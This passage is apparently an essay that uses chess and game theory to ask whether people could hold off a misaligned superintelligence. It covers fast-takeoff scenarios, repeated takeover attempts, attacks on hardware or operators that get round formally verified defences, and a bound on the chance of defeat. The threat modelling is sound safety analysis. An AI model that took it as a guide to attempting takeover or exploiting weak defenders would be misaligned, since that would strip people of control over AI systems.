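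Even a contest that favours the defender won't help people whose AI is much weaker than the system they face. *Foom & Doom 1* argues that a future kind of AI could go from seeming irrelevant to being superintelligent with very little research, perhaps 30 person-years or less. Nobody would have deployed AI of that kind before the takeover, so people would have nothing comparable to defend them. The post acknowledges that this view is unusual and contrasts it with *AI 2027*, a scenario in which crossing the same gap takes millions of person-years of research. If progress is that gradual, or if several developers stay close in capability, people are much more likely to have strong AI of their own.

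Miles said on Clearer Thinking that he expects a general system to beat a narrow one by moving the conflict into an area the narrow one doesn't understand. He also thinks a safe AI that only answers questions would probably be little help against an unsafe one that can act freely. So if people have to limit their AI to keep it safe, they might end up in the position of the slightly weaker engine or of the amateur, depending on how much the limits weaken it.

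### What counts as a draw?

People only have to stay in control to avoid defeat by a misaligned system, even if they never destroy it. The nearest equivalent of a draw is therefore an outcome in which people keep control but fail to remove the system.

A chess draw protects the weaker player because it ends the game, which a stalemate with an AI system might not do. If the system can try again, a draw only delays the result, as in Blass's example of players who replay every draw until somebody wins. If it also gains resources in the meantime, its next attempt will start from a better position. A failed attempt could instead be closer to a win for people, if it reveals the system and gives them a chance to shut it down.

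Some defences might hold however intelligent the attacker is, as a fortress in chess holds against a player of any skill. Barak and Edelman suggest that people with AI help could greatly expand the use of formally verified software, which comes with a mathematical proof that it meets its specification. But the proof covers only what the specification describes. An attacker could still target the hardware or the people who run the software, just as Lisý and Bowling's simple opponent beat a poker program by making bets its designers had left out.

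Nobody knows whether the contest as a whole is more like chess, where careful defence usually earns a draw, or more like Go.

### What a bound would need

The limit on losses from game theory shows what people would have to know. Suppose that the conflict is a two-player game with fixed rules and exactly opposed interests, and that the only question is whether the defender is defeated. Let v be the chance of defeat when both sides play perfectly from the starting position. Let ε be the defender's exploitability, the extra chance of defeat against the opponent best suited to beat it. Then the chance of defeat against any opponent, however intelligent, is at most

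q = v + ε

Starting resources affect both terms. titotal argues that a large enough lead makes v close to zero, and that people with such a lead can play well enough to keep ε small. Miles expects ε to be large, because people facing a superior opponent would make mistakes it could exploit.

At queen odds, v for the human player is almost certainly zero. Even so, titotal lost one game in ten. Results against one opponent give only a rough minimum for exploitability, so ε was at least about 10%, and the Leela bots' results suggest that it was much higher.

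People find it hard to judge how far they are from perfect play. *The Tale of the Top-Tier Intellect* is a parable about a chess player who thinks a professional can't be much better than he is. He reasons that the professional may have played two or three times as many games, but that the most important lessons come early and nobody can learn them twice. A young woman asks whether he would bet money on beating the professional. The player is right that practice has diminishing returns, but a small advantage on each move can still add up to a large one over a game.

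The bound also depends on who chooses the time. If the system does, people have to use the highest value that q reaches at any time when the system could act. If it gets n attempts, and the chance of defeat in each is at most q, the chance that people lose at least once is at most

1 − (1 − q)^n

Games help to estimate some of these quantities much more than others.

| Quantity | What games can show | What they leave open |
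| --- | --- | --- |
| Defender's shortfall from best play | Even very strong players can have large weaknesses, and a loss can reveal one | How exploitable people and institutions are |
| Starting resources | Skill can make up for some handicaps, but not for every handicap | How much computing power, money or military force would offset a given lead in intelligence |
| Who chooses the time | Very little, because the players agree when to start | How early a system could act, and how soon people would notice |
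| Number of attempts | How small risks add up | How many serious attempts there would be, and how similar they are |
| Whether one loss is final | Almost nothing, because players can start another game | Which failures people could recover from |

The formula also assumes fixed rules and only two sides. New technologies and changing alliances break those assumptions, so even good estimates of every quantity in the table might not give a reliable bound.

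### When one loss is final

Suppose people face 100 independent contests with misaligned systems and have a 1% chance of losing each one. The chance of losing at least once is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%. It passes 50% after 69 contests.

A chess rating reflects average results, so it is the wrong measure of danger if the first loss ends everything. A player who draws 99 games and loses one scores 49.5%, which is only about 3.5 Elo points behind the opponent.

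Yudkowsky says people could probably work out how to align a superintelligence if they had unlimited time and retries, which the usual process of science assumes. Whether they would get retries depends on how bad the first failures are. People can learn from a system that causes damage and is then shut down, but they can't correct a mistake that gives a system lasting control.

The 63% figure depends heavily on the assumption that the contests are independent. The table shows how it changes under other assumptions, all with a 1% chance of defeat in the first contest.

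| Assumption | Chance of at least one defeat in 100 contests |
| --- | --- |
| Always 1%, independent | 63% |
| A 10% chance that people share a hidden weakness, which gives a 10% chance of defeat in each contest; otherwise no risk | 10% |
| People learn, and the risk halves after each contest | 2% |
| The systems improve, and the risk rises by 0.1 percentage points after each contest | 99.8% |

So the overall risk could be 2% or nearly 100%, depending on which side improves faster.

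If contests are independent, keeping the overall risk below 1% would require the chance of defeat in each contest to be at most about one in 10,000. To be 95% confident of a rate that low from experience alone, people would need to see about 30,000 contests without a defeat. Chess engines can play that many games in a single test, but people could not safely run such a test when one loss would be final.
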